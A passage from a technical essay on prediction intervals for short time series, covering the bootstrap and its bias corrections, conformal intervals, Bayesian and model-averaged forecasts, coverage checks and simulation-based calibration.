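Re-estimation added about two percentage points of coverage with 25 observations and less than half a point with 100. Yet the full bootstrap did no better than the ordinary plug-in interval, which surprised Pascual and colleagues. The likely reason is that the plug-in interval assumes a normal distribution, which was correct here, while the bootstrap must estimate the tails from about 25 residuals and cannot draw a shock larger than the largest of them. An analyst who trusts the normal assumption can draw the shocks in steps 2 and 4 from a fitted normal distribution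 and still re-estimate the parameters.

The advantage of re-estimation is clearer in a persistent series. The AR(2) in the 1999 paper has coefficients of 1.75 and −0.76, which put it close to a unit root. With 25 observations and normal shocks, the bootstrap's nominal 80% intervals three steps ahead contained 73.3% of outcomes, and the plug-in method's contained 70.0%. For 95% intervals, the figures were 89.3% and 87.4%. Coverage of the 95% intervals varied between series, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points under both methods.

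The case for the bootstrap is strongest when the shocks are skewed. When they followed an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail, the plug-in interval from 25 observations had about the right total coverage one step ahead, at 92.3%, but 7.2% of outcomes fell above it and only 0.6% below. With the bootstrap interval, 4.1% fell above and 4.3% below. With 100 observations, 5.6% of outcomes still fell above the plug-in interval, when 2.5% was intended. A shop that set its stock at the plug-in upper limit would run out more than twice as often as planned, and more data would not fix this.

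*Effects of Parameter Estimation on Prediction Densities* (1999), the working-paper version of the parameter study, applies the method to a hormone measured in a woman's blood every ten minutes. An AR(1) fitted to 40 measurements had right-skewed residuals. The 80% plug-in intervals contained three of the next eight values, and the bootstrap intervals contained five without being longer. Eight neighbouring values from one person are weak evidence, and most of the improvement probably came from accounting for the skewness rather than for estimation error.

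One of the 1999 results looks like a mistake. In a series that needs differencing twice, with normal shocks, nominal 80% plug-in intervals three steps ahead contained 89% of outcomes with 25 observations and 92% with 100. An error in the formula for the plug-in variance is a more plausible explanation than a serious weakness in the plug-in method, which is how Pascual and colleagues interpret the result. With the right model and shock distribution, the coverage of plug-in intervals should approach 80% as the data accumulate, but these intervals were still 40% too long with 100 observations.

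### Correcting the bootstrap for low persistence

The basic bootstrap compounds the downward bias in $\hat\phi$. Suppose the true $\phi$ is 0.9 and thirty observations give the typical estimate of 0.78. The artificial series then have a persistence of 0.78, and estimates from them average about 0.67 by the same bias formula. The simulated futures use these second estimates. At 0.67, the forecast standard deviation ten steps ahead is 37% below the true value, compared with 26% below at 0.78. The spread of the estimates offsets part of this shortfall, but not necessarily all of it.

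Kim (2001), in *Bootstrap-after-Bootstrap Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models*, found that standard bootstrap intervals are often too narrow, especially at or near a unit root. The bootstrap-after-bootstrap uses a first round of artificial series only to measure the bias. In the example, the estimates fall from 0.78 to 0.67, and adding this drop of 0.11 back to 0.78 gives a corrected estimate of 0.89. The second round builds its series from 0.89 and adds 0.11 to each new estimate before forecasting. At 0.89, the ten-step standard deviation is only 3% too low.

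However, estimates vary, so the correction can overshoot. It would raise an estimate of 0.93 from thirty observations to about 1.06, which implies explosive growth. Analysts who are sure the series is stationary usually shrink the correction until the result is below 1.

Other versions replace the estimator. Clements and Kim, in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregressive time series*, compared a bootstrap correction of least squares with two less biased estimators, one by Roy and Fuller and one by Andrews and Chen. All three performed better than the uncorrected bootstrap for highly persistent series. The method in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregression using asymptotically mean-unbiased estimators* also chooses the number of lags again for each artificial series, so that the intervals reflect uncertainty about the lag length. The paper reports very good results in small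 samples. Kim's R package *BootPR* computes bias-corrected forecasts and bootstrap-after-bootstrap intervals.

### Event counts in clinical trials

Predicting how many more events will occur in a group under observation shows that a large sample does not always make the plug-in method safe. Tian, Meng and colleagues consider products that enter service together, some of which have already failed. With $n$ units, chance makes the future number of failures vary by an amount proportional to $\sqrt n$. The error in the estimated failure probability shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, but it applies to all the remaining units, so it also shifts the forecast by an amount proportional to $\sqrt n$. The ratio $v$ of the parameter term to the noise term therefore never shrinks. They prove that the coverage of a plug-in upper bound with nominal level $1-\alpha$ converges to a limit that simplifies to

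$$
\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}}{\sqrt{1+v}}\right),
$$

where $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the normal percentile. If the two terms are equal, a nominal 95% bound holds only 87.8% of the time, however large the sample. One of their examples has 20,000 steam-generator tubes but only eight cracks in three years, from which the owner needs a forecast for the next seven. Calibration does converge to the right coverage in this problem, and averaging over bootstrap estimates performs better still.

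In *Prediction Intervals for Interim Events in Randomized Clinical Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints* (first posted in January 2026), Ratti, Perlino and colleagues adapt the bootstrap average to medical trials, where patients join at different dates and some drop out. They calculate the exact distribution of the future count for each bootstrap estimate, then average these distributions. This is the Bayesian calculation with bootstrap estimates in place of posterior draws. When they compared the bootstrap and plug-in methods in simulated trials of 1,000 patients, nominal 95% bootstrap intervals had at least 95% coverage in every scenario. Plug-in coverage was always lower. It improved with longer patient follow-up but stayed below 95% in long-range forecasts.

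They also applied the bootstrap to data on 804 children with leukaemia, of whom 164 had relapsed, died or had another such event by June 2017. Another 62 events followed in the next four years. That count was below the intervals from all three standard survival models but within the intervals from more flexible models.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction does not need a correct model. In the split version, the analyst fits a model to the first part of the series, forecasts the rest, and records the absolute errors. If there are $m$ errors, the interval for a new value is the forecast plus or minus the $k$-th smallest error, where $k$ is $(1-\alpha)(m+1)$ rounded up.

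The argument assumes only that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. With 19 past errors, the next one then has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest of the 20, so an interval as wide as the largest past error contains the new value 95% of the time. With 18 errors, the 95% interval would have to be as wide as the 19th smallest, which does not exist, so it is infinitely wide. A finite 90% interval requires at least nine errors, and a finite 99% interval requires at least 99.

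Nineteen errors require at least 19 held-out observations, nearly half of a 40-point series. *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) computes each error from held-out values only, so a model that predicts from past values needs more. An AR(1) forecast one year ahead needs 20 held-out observations. A forecast ten years ahead, which depends on the value ten years earlier, would need 29 and leave eleven for fitting.

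The interval's width also varies widely from sample to sample. With 19 to 38 errors, the 95% interval depends only on the largest one. For 19 independent normal errors, the half-width falls between 1.5 and 3.0 standard deviations in 90% of samples. The half-width of a t interval from an AR(1) fitted to all forty observations would vary only from about 1.6 to 2.4, ignoring error in the coefficients. One conformal interval in twenty would contain the next value less than 85.4% of the time, even though average coverage is exactly 95%.

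Dependence over time breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds. Barber and Pananjady simulated series in which each error was the sum of the current shock and the $t$ previous ones. Coverage of nominal 90% intervals fell below 90% for every positive $t$, although the forecasts used the true regression function. The shortfall appeared proportional to $t$ divided by the number of errors. They prove a bound of this form for a wide class of series in which dependence fades, which explains why the method often works well on long series. With only twenty errors, the bound allows a much larger shortfall.

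Newer methods try to learn the dependence, for instance by giving more weight to errors from periods that resemble the present. Neglia, Cini and colleagues (2025), in *RESCP*, note that fitting a complex model for this purpose can fail in small samples. Their method avoids the fitting, but any unequal weighting reduces the effective number of errors. If weights fall by 10% with each step into the past, 20 errors count as about 15 equally weighted ones. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, study how far the share of values inside such intervals can differ by chance from its expected level. When dependence is very strong, that share does not follow a normal distribution even in large samples.

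Conformal intervals are still attractive when the analyst distrusts the model, because they are built from forecast errors on held-out data. If the software has estimated a real drift as zero, those errors will still reflect the drift. Someone with 100 observations who needs only an 80% interval can hold back 30 of them to measure the errors.

### How the methods compare with Bayesian intervals

| Method | Main assumptions | Work for one series | Near a unit root |
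|---|---|---|---|
| Added variance | Correct model, reliable standard errors | One fit | Keeps the low estimate of persistence |
| Calibration | Correct model and shock distribution | Hundreds of refits | Simulates from persistence that is too low |
| Bootstrap | Correct model, independent shocks of any shape | About 1,000 refits | Adds to the bias unless corrected |
| Conformal | Exchangeable or weakly dependent errors | One fit to part of the data | Errors at long horizons are strongly dependent |
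| Bayesian | Correct model and shock distribution, plus a prior | Direct draws or MCMC | Depends on the prior and the first observation |

Differences in computing time matter little for an autoregression, because a thousand least-squares fits run quickly. In a state space model, each refit is a numerical search. If a search takes 50 evaluations of the likelihood, a thousand refits take 50,000, several times as many as an MCMC run of 10,000 steps. Calibrating a bootstrap interval can take a million refits, because it nests one simulation inside another.

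Near a unit root, flat-prior intervals and uncorrected bootstrap intervals both fall somewhat short of their nominal coverage. A bias-corrected bootstrap addresses this shortfall directly and is a good choice for an office that needs correct long-run coverage and cannot defend a prior. A Bayesian can achieve something similar by including the first observation in the likelihood or by choosing a prior that favours persistence.

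A prior has a clearer advantage when the likelihood peaks at zero drift. A bootstrap that starts from a zero estimate simulates series with no drift, and Stock and Watson's large-sample results imply that 66% to 96% of them will again give an estimate of zero. The bootstrap therefore hardly widens the forecast, but averaging over a prior on the drift does. Ratti and colleagues see a similar role for Bayesian methods when earlier trials or patient registries provide evidence, but warn that a defensible prior is hard to construct when patients have been followed only briefly, which is also when the data contain the least information about later events.

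## Checking the forecast, and uncertainty about the model

A 90% forecast interval should contain the future value 90% of the time. An analyst can check this by holding back the latest observations, forecasting them and counting how many fall inside their intervals. With a short series, this test often cannot distinguish good intervals from poor ones.

### What twenty outcomes can show

Suppose a nominal 90% interval really covers 80%. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it contains 18 or more out of 20 is

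$$
\sum_{k=18}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{20-k}\approx 0.21 .
$$

The faulty interval therefore reaches or exceeds its nominal rate about one time in five, while a correct one does so only two times in three. Rejecting any interval that contains 15 or fewer outcomes would wrongly reject a correct interval 4% of the time, but would detect the faulty one only 37% of the time.

Detecting this shortfall in coverage 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 70 independent outcomes. Smaller shortfalls are much harder to detect. For example, nominal 90% plug-in intervals from an AR(1) fitted to thirty observations cover about 87% of outcomes, and detecting that difference equally reliably takes nearly 700 outcomes.

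Forecasts are even harder to check at long horizons. If the analyst fits the model to at least twenty of the forty growth rates, the rest provide eleven outcomes to compare with ten-year-ahead forecasts. But neighbouring forecasts share nine of their ten future shocks, and only the first and last forecast periods do not overlap each other.

### Rolling origins, scores and pooling

A rolling-origin test uses the data more fully. The analyst fits the model to the first part of the series, forecasts the next value, adds the observed value to the data, refits the model, and repeats these steps to the end of the series. Chatfield describes an early version from 1971, in which Williams and Goodman forecast the monthly number of business telephone lines. Their forecast errors looked more like a skewed gamma distribution than a normal one, so they took their prediction limits from the percentiles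 of the errors.

The test slightly overstates the effect of parameter uncertainty, because the early forecasts use fewer observations than the final one. If the shortfall in coverage is proportional to $1/n$, one-step forecasts made after 20 to 39 observations have an average shortfall about 1.4 times that of a forecast made after 40. The analyst also has to choose the model again at every step, because otherwise later data influence the earlier forecasts.

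Scores use more information than a count of hits and misses. The interval score for a nominal coverage of 90% is the width of the interval plus, for a miss, 20 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest limit, and lower scores are better. Raising the upper limit by a small amount $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to the width and subtracts $20\delta$ from the penalty if the outcome is above the new limit. This lowers the expected score as long as the probability of a higher outcome exceeds 1 in 20, so the best upper limit is the true 95% point. By the same argument, the best lower limit is the 5% point. Scoring rules that favor the true distribution in this way are called proper.

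The log score uses the size of every error. For a normal forecast, it depends on the squared error measured in forecast standard deviations. A correctly centred normal forecast whose 90% interval covers only 80% of outcomes has a standard deviation 22% too small. With 20 outcomes, a test on the sum of those squares would detect this 52% of the time, compared with 37% for a test that counts how many outcomes fall inside the interval. But a forecast with the correct standard deviation would get the better total log score in only three out of four sets of 20 outcomes.

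An analyst with many similar series can pool the results. With one independent outcome from each of 500 products, an estimated coverage near 90% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. But outcomes from the same month share shocks. If misses have a correlation of just 0.05 across products, the 500 outcomes provide only about as much information as 19 independent ones, so the forecasts should span many different dates. Good average coverage can also hide offsetting errors, as with TimesFM-3. Separate results for slow and fast sellers, or for short and long histories, would reveal some of these errors.

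### Simulating from the fitted model

An analyst can also measure coverage by simulating as many series as needed from the fitted model and refitting the model to each, as in calibration. *Bayesian Seasonal Adjustment for Survey Time Series* (Tam, 2026) gives a recent example with series of 120 months, slightly longer than those considered here.

To remove seasonal movements from monthly employment figures, statistical offices use methods that treat each survey estimate as exact. Tam instead models each estimate as the sum of a trend, a seasonal effect and a sampling error whose variance the office knows. The trend follows a random walk, and the seasonal pattern may drift. The data are full-time employment from 2014 to 2023 for Australia and for the Australian Capital Territory, where sampling error is about four times as large relative to employment.

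Tam estimated the variances by maximum likelihood, simulated 500 series for each area, and ran the Bayesian method on every series, re-estimating the variances each time. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the simulated trend.

| Area | Method | Trend level | Monthly change in trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Sampling error modelled | 94.6% | 94.5% |
| Australia | Sampling error ignored | 78.8% | 64.3% |
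| Capital Territory | Sampling error modelled | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| Capital Territory | Sampling error ignored | 68.2% | 50.8% |

These intervals are for the trend in months already surveyed. They are not prediction intervals, which would also have to account for the new shocks and new sampling error in a future survey figure. Tam writes that the simulation confirms nominal coverage, but it does so only for Australia as a whole.

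Tam attributes the shortfall in the smaller area to the sampler, which draws the variance of the trend's drift given the current trend path and so may understate the uncertainty about that variance. This is doubtful, because alternating draws of this kind converge to the full posterior. A prior that favours small drifts, or too few draws, is a more likely cause. For the real Capital Territory series, the posterior mean of the drift's standard deviation was 1,491 people a month, while the simulation used the maximum-likelihood estimate, 1,825, as the true value. If the posterior was similarly low in the simulated series, the intervals would have been too narrow. The sampler also started from the true parameters, which analysts don't know when they work with real data.

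A simulation like this relies on the model's assumptions, so it cannot reveal problems caused by wrong ones. Tam's simulated sampling errors are independent from month to month, but seven-eighths of the real survey's sample stays the same from one month to the next, so the real errors are correlated. Tam calculates that ignoring the correlation overstates the standard deviation of the survey's monthly change by 24% to 45%, and concludes that the intervals are too wide. Persistent sampling error could also show up as a movement in the model's estimated trend, which would put the intervals in the wrong place.

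### Testing the computation

Poor coverage in a simulation may come from the prior or from a program that computes the posterior wrongly. Simulation-based calibration tests the program. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, give the procedure:

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a series with that value.
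3. Run the program on the series to get, say, 99 posterior draws.
4. Count how many of the 99 draws lie below the value from step 1. This count is its rank, from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat several hundred times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

Given the simulated series, the value from step 1 has the same distribution as a correct posterior draw, so it is equally likely to take any place in the order. The histogram should therefore be flat apart from chance variation. If the program's posteriors are too narrow, the true value falls too often at one end or the other, and the histogram is U-shaped. Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and ones that are too low produce too many high ranks. Correlated MCMC draws cause spikes at both ends, so the analyst should keep only draws far enough apart to be nearly independent.

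Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulations for each bar of the histogram, so 20 bars need about 400 fits, which is feasible for a short series. In astronomy, *Modelling variability power spectra of active galaxies from irregular time series* (2025) used the method to check two samplers on a model with three parameters.

The histogram can be flat even when the program has a serious mistake. A program that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior passes the test, because the true value is also a draw from the prior. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) therefore recommends ranking the log-likelihood as well as the parameters. When a program omitted one of 20 data points, the joint log-likelihood showed only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 simulations, but the likelihood of the omitted point revealed the error fairly quickly. A program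 that misaligns the lags in an autoregression could omit an observation in the same way.

Checks that simulate data from the prior also have difficulty with vague priors. Tam's prior for each variance is an inverse-gamma distribution with both parameters equal to 0.01. About 60% of the draws from it exceed $10^{20}$, so most of the simulated series would look nothing like employment data. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) propose staying closer to the real data by drawing the parameters from the posterior instead. The analyst simulates new data from each draw, fits the model to the real and simulated data together, and ranks the original draw among draws from the new fit. In a model with 50 groups of five observations, this check found errors that the prior-based version had missed because they affected only a small part of the prior's range.

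The second fit has to include the real data as well as the simulated data. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens if the analyst draws from the posterior but refits to the simulated data alone. With a standard normal prior and one observation $y$ with variance 1, the exact posterior has mean $y/2$ and standard deviation 0.71. The check would wrongly report a fault, and correcting for it would move the mean to $3y/4$ and reduce the standard deviation to 0.61.

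The same idea, applied with draws from the prior, can correct the intervals from an approximate method. Cai and colleagues widen the intervals by whatever factor gives the right coverage in the simulations. In a standard example about coaching in eight schools, a variational approximation's intervals for the average effect had to be made about 2.5 times as wide.

Talts and colleagues stress that calibration only tests whether the computation is correct. A program that implements the wrong model without error will still pass. Neither a coverage simulation nor a rolling-origin test on one short series can show that the model is right.

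### Choosing a model on the same data

A posterior predictive distribution averages over the parameters of one model, which the analyst has often chosen by trying several on the same data. Chatfield finds it illogical to admit that the true model is unknown, by searching a wide class of models, and then to forecast as if the chosen one had been known from the start.

Searching for variables also distorts the estimates. Suppose an analyst with thirty observations tries ten unrelated explanatory variables with no real effect and keeps the one that fits best. There is a 40% chance that at least one of them looks significant at the 5% level. On average, the best of the ten reduces the residual sum of squares as much as 3.8 useless variables chosen in advance would, and it adds correspondingly more error to the next forecast. A 90% regression interval that counts the chosen variable as one ordinary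 coefficient is about 9% too narrow, and its actual coverage is about 87%.

The gap between errors on new data and errors on the fitted data can be larger for more flexible models. When Faraway and Chatfield fitted neural networks to a well-known series of airline passenger numbers, the standard deviation of the forecast errors on new data was about twice that of the errors on the fitted data. The ratio was larger for the more complicated networks.

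Sometimes the data don't show which model to use, even though the choice greatly affects the prediction intervals. Chatfield describes a series for which a stationary AR(2) model and a non-stationary model were both plausible fits. The non-stationary model gave much wider intervals, and the difference in width was far larger than any allowance for parameter uncertainty. The wider intervals proved more realistic, because the series rose sharply near its end.

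Chatfield cites David Draper's study of ten econometric models for forecasting the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. None of the models' forecast intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the total forecast variance to uncertainty about the future within the selected model. A normal 90% interval based on a fifth of the variance would cover only 54% of outcomes, even if it were correctly centred.

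### Averaging over models

Bayesian model averaging treats the model as another unknown. With candidate models $M_1,\dots,M_K$, the forecast is

$$
p(y_{n+h}\mid y_{1:n})=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(y_{n+h}\mid y_{1:n},M_k)\;p(M_k\mid y_{1:n}),
$$

and the weights are

$$
p(M_k\mid y_{1:n})\;\propto\; p(M_k)\int p(y_{1:n}\mid\theta_k,M_k)\,p(\theta_k\mid M_k)\,d\theta_k .
$$

Each model's weight is its prior probability times its likelihood averaged over the prior on its parameters. The variance of the combined forecast includes the differences between the models' forecasts as well as the variance within each model.

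Suppose a series is 2 units above its average, and shocks have a standard deviation of 1. A stationary AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.8 forecasts 0.2 units above the average in ten years, with a standard deviation of 1.7. A random walk forecasts 2 units above, with a standard deviation of 3.2. If the two models have equal weight, the combined forecast is 1.1 units above, with a standard deviation of 2.7. An analyst who picked the AR(1) would report an interval little more than half as wide as the random walk's.

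The weights depend on the priors much more than the forecasts within each model do. Suppose an AR(1) and an AR(2) have equal prior probability, and the AR(2)'s second coefficient is estimated at 0.32 with a standard error of 0.16. If that coefficient has a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the AR(2) gets 65% of the weight. If the prior standard deviation is 5, it gets only 19%, because most of that prior lies on values that fit the data very poorly. The coefficient's posterior mean only rises from 0.29 to 0.32. A flat prior on the extra coefficient does not integrate to one, so it gives no meaningful weight. Default priors that work well within one autoregression are therefore unsuitable for comparing autoregressions of different orders.

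The weights also depend on which models are on the list of candidates. If the list contains five similar autoregressions and one random walk, equal prior probabilities give the autoregressions 83% of the weight before any data are used. The weights add up to one even if every candidate is wrong. Martin and colleagues point out that model averaging still assumes that the true process is among the candidates. If the average of Draper's ten models missed the 1990 oil price, nobody could have predicted the miss from the weights.

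### Fitting the forecast to a scoring rule

An analyst who thinks that all the models are wrong can aim for good forecasts instead of the true parameters. Martin and colleagues describe a method by Loaiza-Maya and co-authors that replaces the likelihood with a measure of past forecasting performance:

$$
p_w(\theta\mid y_{1:n})\;\propto\;\exp\!\Big[-w\sum_{t}S_t(\theta)\Big]\,p(\theta).
$$

Here $S_t(\theta)$ is the score of the forecast of $y_t$ that parameters $\theta$ would have given from the earlier values, and $w$ sets how strongly the scores count. Lower scores are better. With the log score and $w=1$, the exponential is the product of the one-step forecast densities, which is the likelihood, so the result is the ordinary posterior. With the interval score, the method gives more weight to parameters that would have put the interval limits in the right places, even if they describe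 the middle of the distribution badly. Martin and colleagues report that forecasts made this way often do better on the chosen score when the model is wrong.

Short series limit the benefit. About four of forty growth rates fall outside a good 90% interval, and the interval score depends heavily on those four. The analyst also has to choose $w$ beforehand, and a short series provides little information for choosing it. This choice affects the allowance for parameter uncertainty: when the data dominate the prior, doubling $w$ shrinks the spread of the parameters by about 30%. The same approach can set the weights in a combination of models without assuming that one of them is true, but those weights are just as hard to estimate from forty observations.

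### The recession of 2009

All these methods rely on past data, so they fail when the future is different enough. In the 2009 recession, for example, growth fell below the 90% intervals that Helske and Nyblom had computed from growth between 1962 and 2001. They calculated that an interval would have needed a nominal coverage of 99.2% for Spain and 99.8% for the United Kingdom to reach the 2009 figure.

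If the forecast distributions are roughly normal, those intervals are about 1.6 and 1.9 times as wide as the 90% intervals. Allowing for parameter uncertainty had widened the ten-year intervals by only 15% and 8%.

Judging from the series alone, Helske and Nyblom think 2009 was more likely a very unlucky draw from an unchanged process than a sign that the process had changed, because growth in 2010 and 2011 was back within the intervals. British growth had also dropped sharply in 1974 and 1980, so they had expected an occasional outlier there. But they add that, because of the euro crisis, a structural break is worth taking seriously for forecasts from 2012 onwards.

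The usual remedies help only after a break. For example, Clements and Hendry recommend forecasting from differences, so that the forecast follows the latest level instead of returning to an old average. That works well after a permanent shift, but in 2009 it would have predicted another deep recession for 2010, when growth recovered.

### What to report

Chatfield prefers to compute intervals under the usual assumptions and to spell those assumptions out for the user. He also advises 90% or 80% intervals in place of 95%, because the tails are where a wrong model does the most damage. A report on a forecast from a short series should state:

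1. The number of observations and the dates they cover, and whether the analyst left out earlier data. A reader may judge forty years that exclude a depression differently from forty that include one.
2. Every model the analyst tried, and how the final one was chosen. An AR(1) fixed in advance deserves more trust than one that won a search among twenty models.
3. The prior for each parameter, in terms the reader can picture, such as the range of average growth rates it treats as plausible. A plug-in forecast should carry a note that it treats the estimates as exact.
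4. The method of inference, with the result of any check on the computation. For an approximation, this includes whether it tends to make intervals too narrow.
5. How far the limits move under other reasonable priors and models. If a random walk fits almost as well as a stationary model, the reader should see both intervals.
6. The uncertainties that the interval leaves out. For the growth forecast, these would include later revisions to the data, a change in the long-run average, and a crisis unlike any in the forty years.
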